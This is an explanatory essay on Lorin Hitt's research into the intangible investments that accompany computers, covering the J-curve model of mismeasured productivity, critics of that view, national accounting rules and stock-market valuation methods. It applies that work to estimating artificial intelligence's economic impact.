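# What Lorin Hitt's research on intangible assets implies for measuring AI's economic impact

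## What Hitt found about computers and the investments around them

Lorin Hitt is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies how information technology affects the firms that buy it. Since the mid-1990s Hitt has worked on this question with Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT and now at Stanford, mostly using data on large American companies. They concluded that hardware is a small part of what a firm spends to make computers useful. Most of the spending goes to training, redesigning work and similar investments, which accountants mostly leave off the balance sheet. Economists now ask whether the same is true of artificial intelligence.

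The research grew out of what became known as the productivity paradox: American companies bought many computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity grew slowly. Brynjolfsson and Hitt recount in *Beyond Computation* (2000) that service-sector computer investment per white-collar worker rose several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989, while measured output per worker hardly moved. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics."

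Much of the argument concerns growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth that measured growth in capital and labor doesn't explain. Suppose a bakery's output rises 5% in a year, and its extra ovens and staff hours explain three percentage points of that. The other two points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is a remainder, any input or output that statisticians fail to count distorts it.

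Results for individual firms differed from the national totals. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, and separately Frank Lichtenberg, studied data from 1988 to 1992 on more than 300 large firms. In most estimates, each dollar of computer capital added over 60 cents a year to output, compared with an expected annual cost of about 42 cents. Either firms were passing up easy profits by buying too few computers, or they were paying for something else that the data left out.

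Brynjolfsson and Hitt leaned toward the explanation that measured returns on computers look high because some of the spending that produces them isn't counted. If a firm spends $1 million on computers and $4 million on retraining, and gains $2 million a year as a result, an analyst who counts only the computers will compute an annual return of 200%, while the return on the full $5 million is 40%.

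Another possible explanation is that well-run firms buy more computers and would have done well anyway. One study of manufacturing plants found that those using advanced technology had often been more productive before they installed it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this, and the corrections typically raised their estimates, but they conceded that good statistical tools were scarce and that causation ran both ways to some extent. When they controlled for all lasting differences between firms, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They interpreted the drop as a sign of slow-changing work practices that make computers more productive, but good management in general would produce much the same result.

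### The uncounted assets

Brynjolfsson and Hitt treat computing as a general purpose technology, meaning one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The electric motor, an older example, let engineers place machines to suit the work, and the large productivity gains came from rearranging the factory floor. That was a complementary investment, which is spending that raises the return on a technology. Retraining clerks when a firm installs new software is another.

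Such spending can create an intangible asset, which has no physical form but helps a firm produce for years. An example is an order-handling routine that the whole staff knows. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) use the term to include skills, organizational structures and processes, and culture. Intangible assets that consist of processes, decision rights and work practices are called organizational capital.

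Two more terms come from investment theory. An adjustment cost is the output or money a firm gives up to put new capital to work, such as the parcels a warehouse fails to ship while its staff learn a new stock system. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe these costs as the difference in value between a computer on the loading dock and one that is fully part of the organization. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value a company at $300 million and its buildings, machines and inventory would cost $200 million to replace, its q is 1.5. The extra $100 million may reflect intangible assets, but it may also reflect monopoly power or investor optimism.

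*Beyond Computation* illustrates adjustment costs with the case of a large medical products manufacturer it calls MacroMed. The company bought computer-controlled equipment to make a greater variety of products, abolished piece rates and gave workers authority over scheduling. The results were disappointing because line workers kept their old habits. One explained in good faith that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That had been sound advice for the old equipment, but on the new machines it eliminated the flexibility the company had paid for and filled the plant with half-finished goods. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked young staff who had never learned the old ways. Productivity improved so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Rivals could easily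 buy similar machines, but they would have had to work out for themselves how to organize the work around them.

### What 91 software projects cost

With David Fitoussi, Brynjolfsson and Hitt interviewed the managers of 91 business software projects begun since 1997. The projects involved large systems of the kind that run a company's planning, customer records or supply chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported in their part of *Remarks* (2005), by Hall, Lev and colleagues, that computer hardware made up 11% of the initial cost and software 18%. The remaining 71% went to intangibles such as process redesign, deployment and training.

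For a $10 million project, those averages mean $1.1 million for hardware, $1.8 million for software and $7.1 million for everything else. The companies recorded most of the hardware as an asset and most of the intangible spending as a current expense. If the hardware lasts five years and the firm spreads its cost evenly, the first year's accounts include a $220,000 charge for the hardware and the full $7.1 million for the redesign and training. Spreading the $7.1 million over five years as well would reduce its first-year charge to $1.42 million and raise that year's reported profit by almost $5.7 million. Brynjolfsson and Hitt saw some irony in this treatment, since the redesigned processes often outlast the computers.

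Accountants have reasons to count a server as an asset but not a retrained workforce. The server has an invoice and a resale price, while the value of the retraining is highly uncertain. Brynjolfsson and Hitt accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete, because oil reserves count as assets even though the price of oil also swings widely. They added that shareholders and lenders need different things from the accounts. Shareholders care about what a firm will earn across all possible outcomes, while lenders care most about what happens if it fails, because they may then have to take over its assets. Furniture and oil keep most of their value in a failure, but a routine that works only inside that company is worth close to nothing. On this view, book value is most useful to lenders, so some gap between book value and market value would remain even if organizational capital could be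 measured perfectly.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt speak of a ten-to-one ratio of intangibles to hardware, but the cost shares give about eight to one, even with software counted among the intangibles. The projects were also of a type that, they wrote, "inevitably require extensive redesign," so a firm that buys word processors would show a different split. They suggested that the United States held around $2 trillion of computer-related intangibles if their ratios applied to the whole economy, which is a big assumption. The cost shares also measure spending rather than the value of the resulting assets, and a failed reorganization can cost as much as a successful one without creating any asset.

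### Computers, skills and reorganized work

Cost figures show that firms spend on computers and reorganization together, but not whether the two are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested for this in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*.

Hitt and his coauthors surveyed about 400 large American firms in 1995 and 1996. Senior human resource managers reported whether production workers at a typical site worked in self-managing teams, who set the pace and method of work, how many workers received training, and whether the firm screened applicants for education. The researchers matched the answers to an inventory of each firm's computers from 1987 to 1994. They combined seven of the survey items into a single index, ORG, using principal components analysis, which finds the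 weighted combination of answers that best captures how firms differ. Firms score high on ORG when their work is decentralized and their workers are skilled and trained.

Firms with high ORG scores tended to have more computers but not more of other kinds of capital. If rich or fashionable firms simply bought more of everything, high-scoring firms should also have had more buildings and trucks. The researchers also rejected the idea that managers hand out computers as perks, because mainframes and servers would make poor perks.

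The productivity test appears in the 1999 working paper version, which measures decentralization with a closely related index built from six survey items. The researchers split the firms into high and low halves on each of computers, worker skill and decentralized work, then compared firms with similar labor and capital. For each pair of practices, the table gives productivity relative to firms low on both.

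| Pair of practices | High on both | High on the first only | High on the second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and worker skill | +4.2% | −3.2% | −2.9% |
| Worker skill and decentralized work | +3.7% | −5.2% | −4.8% |
| Computers and decentralized work | +6.6% | +0.2% | +0.4% |

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms adopting only one complement were often less productive than firms adopting none. In the old way of working, few computers and less skilled staff suited each other well enough, and firms lost that fit when they changed only part of it.

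The clearest losses in the table come from mismatches between skill and decentralized work, although the result is often told as a warning about computers. The losses in the computers-and-skill row are small enough relative to their margins of error that chance could explain them. Firms with many computers and centralized work neither gained nor lost on average, which is still striking for anyone wondering why computer spending failed to show up in productivity. The survey recorded each firm's work practices only once, at the end of the period, so the researchers could not see whether firms improved after reorganizing.

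### The same kind of spending for AI

For AI, the counterpart of process redesign is reorganizing a workflow, for instance so that a model drafts and a person approves. Firms also have to prepare data, build tests of whether a model's answers are good enough, and give staff time to learn. This work counts as investment here only if its benefit lasts. For example, a set of test cases that the firm reuses on every new model is an asset, while an hour spent checking today's output is a running cost.

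A company case in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (2026), a Stanford study of 51 deployments by Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, is much like MacroMed. The People Space retells it in *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from*. The company's first attempt to use AI in recruiting failed. It had not dealt properly with bias and had treated AI as a fix for a workflow that needed redesign first. On the second attempt, its leaders mapped the process before applying the tool, and the time to screen candidates fell from three hours per role to three minutes. The playbook covers only successful deployments, so it cannot show how often redesign fails to help. The time saved is also on a single task, which does not show that the firm as a whole became more productive.

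Broader evidence supports the same conclusion more loosely. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) studies companies' earnings calls. Among calls that mention investments to support generative AI, 20% refer to computing hardware, 20% to customizing models, 18% to preparing data and 13% to programs that train staff in AI. Executives may find hardware easier to talk about than training, so these counts of mentions are weak evidence of how companies divide their spending. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that firms were more likely to adopt the business version of ChatGPT if they had a large accumulated stock of selling, general and administrative spending per employee, a rough proxy for organizational capital. This helps explain which firms adopt AI but doesn't show which ones gain from it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites interview research on a "productivity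 pressure paradox," in which a company undermines the gains it wants by demanding more output from AI without giving staff time to learn to use it well.

AI may in one respect be harder to track than computers were. Hitt's early studies could use a firm's recorded stock of computers as a marker for the unrecorded assets around it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) points out that companies buying AI model services are making intermediate purchases, like electricity or office supplies, rather than capital investments. A firm that subscribes to AI services may therefore have no comparable stock to record.

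Hitt has said very little about AI's economic impact. The main exception is *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019), by Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, last revised in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. It estimates that intangible capital related to information technology made up about 25% of firms' total assets by 2016, and that this capital seemed to be wearing out faster as AI-based innovations spread. The Wharton School's page on Hitt also lists *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, by the same four economists, whose abstract does not mention AI. Hitt's newest paper listed there, from 2024, is about data analytics in newly public companies. Hitt appears to have published nothing on generative AI since 2023, so co-authors, chiefly Brynjolfsson, and other readers are the ones applying the findings about computers to it.

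Those readers draw three inferences. The first is that official statistics understate AI's contribution because they leave out much of the investment that goes with it. *The Productivity J-Curve*, by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, makes that case. The second is that stock prices reveal AI's value before the accounts do, since investors valued a dollar of computers at several times a dollar of ordinary capital. The third is that AI's gains will lag the spending by years, as the gains from computers did.

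## The case that official statistics understate AI's contribution

The claim that official statistics miss much of AI's contribution extends an older argument about computers. In growth accounting, economists credit each input with a normal return and attribute the remaining growth to total factor productivity (TFP). Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued in 2000 that this method understated computers' contribution. They thought the capital associated with computers, including intangibles, might be five or more times the recorded amount and that it earned more than growth accountants assumed. They estimated that the resulting bias was of the same order as the measured benefit of computers, which other economists then put at about one percentage point of growth a year.

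The bias comes from a decision about what counts as a product. If a company's staff spend a month building a delivery truck for the company's own use, statisticians add the truck to output as an investment. If they spend it redesigning delivery routes instead, statisticians record the wages but no product, even if the new routes save money for ten years. American statisticians treated software that way until 1999. Counting it as investment added 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points to annual GDP growth in the 1990s, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt regarded training and reorganization as a larger case of the same kind. They cited a preliminary estimate by Shinkyu Yang that omitting the intangible assets associated with computer hardware had lowered measured GDP growth by an average of more than one percentage point a year since the early 1980s.

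They also noted that leaving out intangibles distorts measured growth while the stock of intangibles is building up. If firms create new routines only as fast as old ones wear out, the stock stays the same size and leaving it out does not distort growth. When the build-up slows, people and money return to making things that statisticians count, and measured growth rises even if true growth hasn't changed.

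### The J-curve model

Hitt took no part in the next step, which was to turn that observation into a formula. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, published in 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson start from an economy that makes measured output and unmeasured intangible investment at the same time:

```
Y + φI = A × F(K, L, U)
```

Their formula for the error in measured TFP growth, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

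```
measured − true TFP growth
   = −η × (sK·gK + sL·gL)  +  (1 − η) × sU·gU  +  gM
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Measured output |
| I | Quantity of unmeasured intangible investment |
| φ | Price of a unit of that investment, relative to measured output |
| K, L, U | Recorded capital, labor, and the stock of unmeasured intangible capital |
| F | The production function, which gives the output that a set of inputs can yield |
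| A | True TFP |
| η | Unmeasured share of total output, φI / (Y + φI) |
| sK, sL, sU | Payments to each input, divided by measured output |
| gK, gL, gU | Growth rate of each input |
| gM | Growth rate of the measured share of total output, 1 − η |

The formula combines two opposite errors. The first term reflects the labor and capital used to make intangibles. Growth accountants set all the growth in workers and machines against measured output, even though some of it goes into making intangibles, so productivity looks too low. The second term covers the return on those intangibles. Once the redesigned routes are in use, they help produce goods that statisticians count, but because nobody has recorded the routes as an input, their contribution is counted as a gain in efficiency. The last term is negative whenever the unmeasured share of output is rising.

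A hypothetical firm produces 100 of measured output and 2 of intangibles. The next year, with the same inputs, it moves some staff to preparing for a new technology and produces 98 and 4. Total output is 102 in both years, so true TFP growth is zero, but measured output falls by 2% and measured TFP growth is about −2%. In the formula, the whole effect comes through gM, because the measured share of output drops from about 98% to 96%.

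Some years later, the firm has stopped expanding its intangible investment and is using the intangibles it has built. Suppose the services of its intangible stock are worth 4% of measured output and the stock grows 10% a year. The second term is then 4% of 10%, which adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to measured TFP growth before smaller corrections. An analyst would conclude that the firm had become more efficient, when it was using more of an input that the analyst couldn't see. Over time, the error is first negative and then positive, roughly tracing a J. This sequence occurs because firms have to build intangibles before they can use them, and the algebra alone doesn't guarantee it.

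National accountants rarely observe what each kind of capital earns, and usually assign to recorded capital whatever income labor doesn't receive. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson assume that the unmeasured stock grows as fast as recorded capital, which gives them a simpler formula:

```
true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (gI − gK)
```

Here gI is the growth rate of unmeasured investment. Suppose unmeasured investment is 5% of total output, measured TFP growth is 1%, and recorded capital grows 3% a year. If unmeasured investment grows 10% a year, true TFP growth is 1.3%. If its growth slows to 3%, true TFP growth is 0.95%, slightly below the measured rate. The official figures leave out 5% of output in both cases, so the size of the omission is a poor guide to the error in measured growth.

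### Estimates for computers, software and early AI

The same pattern appears in real data on research and development. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that each dollar of R&D capital is accompanied by about a dollar of unrecorded intangibles. But R&D investment has been steady for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel, and adjusted TFP at the end of 2017 was just 1.6% below the official level.

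Computers and software had not stabilized in this way. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting the intangibles related to them raises the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Software adds about 12.4% and hardware about 3.2%. The result depends heavily on an assumption that each dollar of recorded hardware or software comes with nine dollars of unrecorded intangibles. The economists had no firm-level data on computing to estimate this ratio, so they took it from earlier work on share prices, chiefly by Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson in *Intangible Assets*. A lower ratio would shrink the adjustment. The largest published figure for what the statistics miss therefore draws on Hitt's research and is no more reliable than the assumed ratio.

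The growth rates in *The Productivity J-Curve* are less dramatic than the gap in levels.

| Annual TFP growth | Official | Adjusted for intangibles |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown between the periods | 1.23 points | 1.49 points |

By the end of 2004, the adjusted level was already 11.3% above the official one. The gap widened to 15.9% over the next thirteen years, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. That is a large correction to an official rate of 0.4%, but far smaller than the headline figure of 15.9% might suggest.

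For AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the effect in early 2020 as "small but growing." They worked backward from the slowdown in American GDP growth since the years before the 2008 recession. For unrecorded AI-related investment to explain the whole slowdown in 2017, companies would have needed to make $107 billion of it, or between $2.70 and $4.10 for every dollar of recorded corporate AI investment. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much lower. In a 2022 talk on *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson made a similar calculation for Australia. If every dollar of the $1.9 billion that Australians were expected to invest in AI that year came with five dollars of intangibles, GDP would be 0.4% higher than recorded. Both ratios are suppositions, since nobody had measured the ratio for AI.

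### The skeptics' case

Syverson had earlier been a leading critic of the idea that mismeasurement explained slow growth. American labor productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year over the following decade, and some economists suspected that statisticians were not counting the value of smartphones, search engines and social networks. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that to explain the slowdown, the uncounted output would have to be worth at least $2.7 trillion a year by 2015, or $8,400 per person. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. If the missing output had come from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true labor productivity would have had to rise 363%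 in eleven years.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) directly challenge the intangibles argument in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*. They point out that when statistics miss investment, they also miss the capital it creates. Suppose investment makes up 20% of output, capital receives 35% of income, and statisticians understate investment growth by two percentage points every year. Correcting the error raises output growth by 0.4 points (20% of two). Eventually it also raises capital stock growth by two points, which accounts for 0.7 points of output growth (35% of two). True total factor productivity (TFP) growth is then 0.3 points lower than measured. Labor productivity growth is still 0.4 points higher, so whether the statistics understate a technology's contribution can depend on whether one looks at TFP or labor productivity.

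Byrne and colleagues then made the correction with actual estimates of spending on organizational capital, training, branding, design and new financial products, along with better price indexes for computers and software. The adjustments raised measured labor productivity growth by 0.49 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 but by 0.18 points in 2004–2014, which made the measured slowdown larger. They lowered measured TFP growth slightly in both periods.

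For roughly the same years, one team's adjustments raise TFP growth by almost 0.6 points a year and the other's reduce it by about 0.1. The results differ partly because nine dollars of intangibles per dollar of computing is far more than anyone finds by adding up categories of spending. The assumption that the unmeasured stock grows only as fast as recorded capital probably matters too. Software investment grew faster than other investment for most of the period, so the intangibles around software probably did as well. In the general version of the J-curve formula, faster growth in the unmeasured stock reduces true TFP growth. Even for computers, after decades of data, economists have not settled whether counting intangibles raises or lowers TFP growth.

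The two sides agree about the slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that their own adjustment deepened it, and Syverson's 2022 talk explained why it is hard to attribute the slowdown to mismeasurement: the error would have to change in the right direction at about the right time. They argue that AI's timing is different. The offsetting effect that Byrne and colleagues describe begins only once the capital stock has caught up with investment. Before then, as Byrne and colleagues acknowledge, output responds faster than capital, and true TFP growth can temporarily exceed the measured rate. AI spending is at that early stage. The skeptics' evidence is strong against the idea that hidden intangibles explain the slowdown after 2004, but much weaker against the idea that they are lowering measured growth now.

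### What the accounts already count

A better objection in the case of AI is that the accounts already include much of the investment. The United States has counted software as investment since 1999 and R&D since 2013, and it has always counted data centers as structures and equipment. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, attribute half of American labor productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to making and using software, including software R&D. Their figure covers all software, not just AI, but it shows that official statistics have categories for a good part of what AI developers produce.

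Under the 2008 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, a company's database counted as an asset, but the cost of acquiring or producing the data in it did not. The IMF's *Identifying, Valuing, and Reporting Government Data* calls this treatment inadequate and explains that the 2025 revision makes data an asset in its own right. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the revision unanimously, according to Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI*. Only digital data that bring a direct economic benefit qualify, and UN Statistics Division guidance has countries report data and databases as one combined figure because firms usually produce or buy them together. AI programs are still classed as software, but Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* describes a recommendation to list them separately within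 that category, so that countries can distinguish AI from other software when they need to.

Under these changes, some AI-related spending, such as the cost of assembling a company's customer records for a model to use, will count as investment rather than expense, but staff training and the redesign of work will not. Countries will take years to implement the new rules. In the meantime, the American accounts have no line for AI. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Federal Reserve economists had to infer AI's part in recent growth from broader categories of investment, then adjust for the large share of the equipment that is imported.

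Recent estimates of AI's size mostly leave out the hidden investment. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025 and calculate that it grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that the $250 billion is market spending and therefore already in GDP. The remaining dispute is over how much more each dollar buys than it did a year earlier. The answer matters less for total growth than one might expect from the 2,600% figure, because many of the buyers are businesses. If an insurer pays the same for an AI service that has become twice as capable, a better price index doubles both the AI company's real output and the insurer's real input, and GDP stays the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitt made this point about computers,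 arguing that the choice of price index moves productivity between the makers of a technology and its users without changing the total. The total does change when the buyer is a household or a foreign customer, or when the purchase counts as investment.

An OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closer to measuring the missing items because its method for estimating AI investment in European Union countries includes corporate training as well as R&D, data and software. But the method assigns part of each existing spending total to AI, using coefficients based on patents, university programs and workforce statistics, so it can't detect a company that spends unusually heavily on reorganization. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, puts American intangible investment at 15.6% of GDP in 2025, according to The Standard's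 *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*, but that figure covers every kind of intangible, including software and R&D that the official accounts already record.

None of these sources gives a separate figure for the unrecorded investment that goes with AI. In the 91 software projects that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, intangibles cost about $2.40 for every dollar of hardware and software. Applying that ratio to $250 billion of AI output gives a crude guess of around $600 billion a year, or 2% of American GDP. The true figure could easily be much lower. Developers use much of the computing power to train models and to serve consumers, neither of which requires a customer to reorganize anything, and subscribing to a chatbot usually takes a company less work than installing a new planning system.

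### Free services are a separate omission

People often confuse this argument with the argument that GDP ignores the value of free AI tools. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes users who save time or get better results from free chatbots, or from AI features that software companies add without raising the price. It also warns of uncounted costs and risks. Brynjolfsson and Hitt discussed both missing investment and missing benefits to customers in 2000. They complained that official figures showed a bank as only about 80% as productive as in 1977, although customers had since gained 24-hour cash machines.

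The two omissions call for different remedies. Someone who plans a vacation with a free chatbot is better off, but GDP was never meant to include that benefit. Byrne and colleagues argue that free online services mostly help people produce things for themselves in their own time. They compare this to playing soccer with one's children, where GDP counts the price of the ball but not the pleasure of the game. They cite an estimate that such services brought American consumers about $25 billion of additional benefit each year from 2002 to 2011. Including it would have added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, but they think it doesn't belong in a measure of how productively businesses make what they sell.

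Free AI tools used at work are harder to classify. An accountant who uses a free chatbot to finish more tax returns raises measured output, and the gain appears as TFP growth because the statistics don't count the chatbot as an input. An AI feature added to office software at no extra charge is a quality improvement, which a good price index would record. Neither case involves the unrecorded capital investment that the J-curve describes, and evidence that people value free chatbots highly does not show that companies are building such capital.

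### What would settle the size of the gap

The most useful evidence would be an annual survey of what the same representative group of companies spends on AI and on the work around it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt collected this kind of information for software projects, but only once and only for one type of system. An AI survey would have to include the hours that a company's own staff spend on that work, because companies receive no invoice for those hours. It would also have to track the results of the work long enough to show how quickly new models make them obsolete.

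The survey should also cover training and reorganization unrelated to AI. A company that moves its training budget from an accounting system to an AI system invests more in AI-related intangibles, but its total intangible investment stays the same, so measured growth is no more distorted than before. Any estimate that counts only AI-related investment will exaggerate the error in measured growth.

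Such data could be checked against a benchmark. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. For official figures to understate a year's growth by half a percentage point, total unrecorded investment has to rise that year by about $150 billion more than it would if it grew at the same rate as the economy. For the understatement to continue the next year, unrecorded investment has to outgrow the economy by a similar amount again.

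## What stock prices can and cannot reveal about AI investment

No such survey exists, so economists often use share prices instead. Investors have a reason to value a well-trained workforce even when the accounts leave it out. Hitt and his co-authors used this idea to measure the investments firms make alongside computers, and their work is the main precedent for inferring AI's value from the stock market.

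### Twelve dollars for every dollar of computers

Hitt and colleagues ran a market-value regression on data from 1,216 large American firms from 1987 to 1997 to estimate how much each dollar of a given asset adds to a firm's market value. Using ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, they found that a dollar of plant and equipment was associated with about $1.47 of market value and a dollar of computers with about $12.

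In theory both figures should be close to one dollar. If a $1 million warehouse made a firm worth $12 million more, competitors would build warehouses until the premium disappeared, and computers are even easier to buy. Brynjolfsson and Hitt explained the discrepancy with some short algebra in the 2005 remarks by Hall and colleagues. They started from the regression they would run if they could measure everything:

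```
MV = b1·K + b2·C + b3·O + b4·I + error
```

MV is market value, K is ordinary capital, C is computers, O is other recorded assets such as cash, and I is the intangible assets that go with computers. Each b is the market value of one dollar of that asset. Company accounts don't show I, so researchers have to run the regression without it. Suppose that firms hold an average of p dollars of these intangibles for each dollar of computers, and that the intangibles have no separate connection to K or O. Replacing I with p·C gives:

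```
MV = b1·K + (b2 + p·b4)·C + b3·O + error
```

The estimated value of a dollar of computers is therefore b2 + p·b4. If a dollar of computers and a dollar of intangibles are each worth one dollar, an estimate of $12 means that firms hold $11 of intangibles for each dollar of computers.

On these assumptions, a firm that spends $1 million on computers and $11 million on training and new processes becomes worth $12 million more, which is what it spent. A firm that buys the computers and changes nothing else should expect to gain about $1 million, so the $12 is not a return on buying a computer.

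The regression gives only the product of p and b4, so firms might hold $11 of intangibles that investors value at cost, or $5.50 that investors value at twice their cost. The estimates Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported also ranged from about $4 to $20, depending on how they set up the regression.

The best evidence that the extra value comes from complementary investment is the results for ORG, the survey index of decentralized and skilled work. Firms with both high ORG scores and many computers had substantially higher market values than other firms. If investors had just been overpaying for anything to do with computers, it shouldn't have mattered much whether a firm's production workers set their own pace. But good managers might have adopted both computers and decentralized work while raising the firm's value in other ways.

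### Separating price from quantity

A rise in the price of existing capital makes shareholders richer but doesn't help the firm produce more. To separate the two, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, used a method devised by the Stanford economist Robert Hall. They applied it to digital capital, their term for unrecorded assets that complement a firm's recorded investment in information technology (IT). Leaving out depreciation, the method consists of two equations:

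```
V = q × K
q = 1 + α × (K − K0) / K0
```

V is the market value of the digital capital, K is the quantity the firm has now, K0 is the quantity it had a year ago, and q is the price of a unit relative to the cost of buying it. The adjustment-cost parameter, α, measures how disruptive it is to add capital quickly. When firms expand fast, each new unit is expensive to install, and investors pay a premium for units already in place because a competitor would have to face the same disruption. If V, K0 and α are known, the two equations can be solved for q and K.

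Suppose a firm had 100 units last year and investors now value its digital capital at 150.

| Adjustment-cost parameter | Quantity now | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 118 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 112 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 107 | 1.41 |

Tambe and colleagues used a value of 3 and also tested 1.5 and 6. The choice raised or lowered the estimated quantity but had little effect on its pattern over time.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the market value is correct. Suppose the firm's digital capital is really worth 120 and investors overvalue it at 150. With a parameter of 3, the correct value would give a quantity of 105, so the estimate of 112 includes about seven units that don't exist. If investors still value the capital at 150 the next year, the estimated quantity rises to 121 and the price falls to 1.24. If that valuation persists, the quantity approaches 150 and the price approaches one,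 even if the firm never builds anything. A bubble therefore mainly raises the estimated price at first, but the longer it lasts, the more of it the method counts as real capital.

### Digital capital from 1987 to 2016

The method needs a long run of data, so Tambe and colleagues counted firms' IT workers from employment histories on LinkedIn and used their wages as a stand-in for IT investment. They first repeated the 2002 analysis with the older computer data and again got about $12 of market value per dollar of computers, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero. The LinkedIn data gave a firmer result, in which each dollar of annual spending on IT staff was associated with about $14 of market value across 5,215 firms from 1987 to 2016. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because wages are a yearly expense and the computer figure is based on equipment accumulated over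 time.

The separate estimates of digital capital's price and quantity come from 277 firms with data for the whole period. The average firm's digital capital was worth about $5 billion at the height of the dot-com boom and roughly half that in the years after the crash. Its price rose and fell sharply, then stayed close to one. Its quantity grew fairly steadily, apart from a few years of decline after the crash, and by 2016 had reached about 25% of physical capital.

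In their abstract, Tambe and colleagues describe this as at least 25% of firms' assets, which is a much larger claim than a quarter of physical capital. Physical capital made up about 29% of recorded assets in their 2005 data, so a quarter of it would equal only about 7%.

Most of the growth was in the top tenth of firms by market value, while the bottom half accumulated almost none. The 277 firms don't include Google or Facebook, which were founded later, and the concentration was even greater in the larger sample. But the estimates assign value to each firm according to how many IT workers it employs, so they can't show whether one firm's workers built something better than another's.

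Tambe and colleagues concluded that the rise in value after 2010 reflected real productive capacity, since the price had barely moved. But a steady price is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the equations, with a parameter of 3, any value that rises by 5% a year settles at a price of 1.15, whether the cause is new capital or slowly growing optimism. A better argument is that the estimated quantity predicts later productivity, but their productivity regressions don't cover the recent rise. They end around 2000 because the data on firms' computers deteriorated.

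### High prices for AI, with little capital behind them

In the 2019 draft, Tambe and colleagues reported that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. They took this as a sign that investors expected large returns from AI-related intangibles. The abstract and conclusions of the 2020 version don't repeat the finding, but Rock, one of the four economists, returned to it in a presentation to an OECD conference, *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2021). He reported high prices and low quantities for AI-related digital capital, and said that the intangible capital needed to drive revenue had yet to be built.

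Hall's second equation predicts high early prices for any new technology, because the price of capital depends on how fast the stock of capital is growing. With a parameter of 3, capital has a price of 2.5 if its stock grows from 1 to 1.5 in a year, but 1.15 if its stock grows from 100 to 105. Rock also found that firms with 10% more digital capital had about 0.6% to 0.9% more AI skills one to four years later, which is consistent with earlier investments in data and systems making AI easier to adopt. However, a bubble would also produce high prices, low quantities and no extra revenue.

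Investors' reaction to ChatGPT is a clear case of a change in price. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang built a portfolio that gains when firms with workforces more exposed to generative AI outperform less exposed ones. It earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Firms can't retrain a workforce in two weeks, so investors must have been revising their valuations of existing firms. The effect was stronger for firms with more data, which makes sense if AI made their existing data more valuable.

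Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, tracked AI use through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 language models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the firms whose shares rose most when AI use grew outperformed the least exposed firms by 0.6% a week, or about 31% a year before compounding. Adjusting for returns on semiconductor shares reduced the gap to 0.35% a week, so the rally in chip stocks doesn't explain all of it. Borri and colleagues leave open whether investors were earning a reward for risk or learning which firms AI would help. The study measures share returns and has no data on what the firms invested.

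*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) provides the closest thing to evidence of real capital. It uses records of when American companies installed AI products, together with patents filed from 2011 to 2021. After adopting AI, companies had higher market value, spent more on R&D and had TFP about 8.9% higher, relative to companies that hadn't. This suggests that investors were paying for something productive, at least in the years before ChatGPT.

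Two other results from Acharya and colleagues complicate the comparison with computers. Adopters' operating costs did not change significantly, although these costs would include most spending on training and reorganization. Either adopters spent little on such work or they saved about as much elsewhere. Productivity also fell at companies that had not adopted AI, possibly because adopters took some of their business. To the extent that this happened, adopters' higher market value overstates the gain to the economy.

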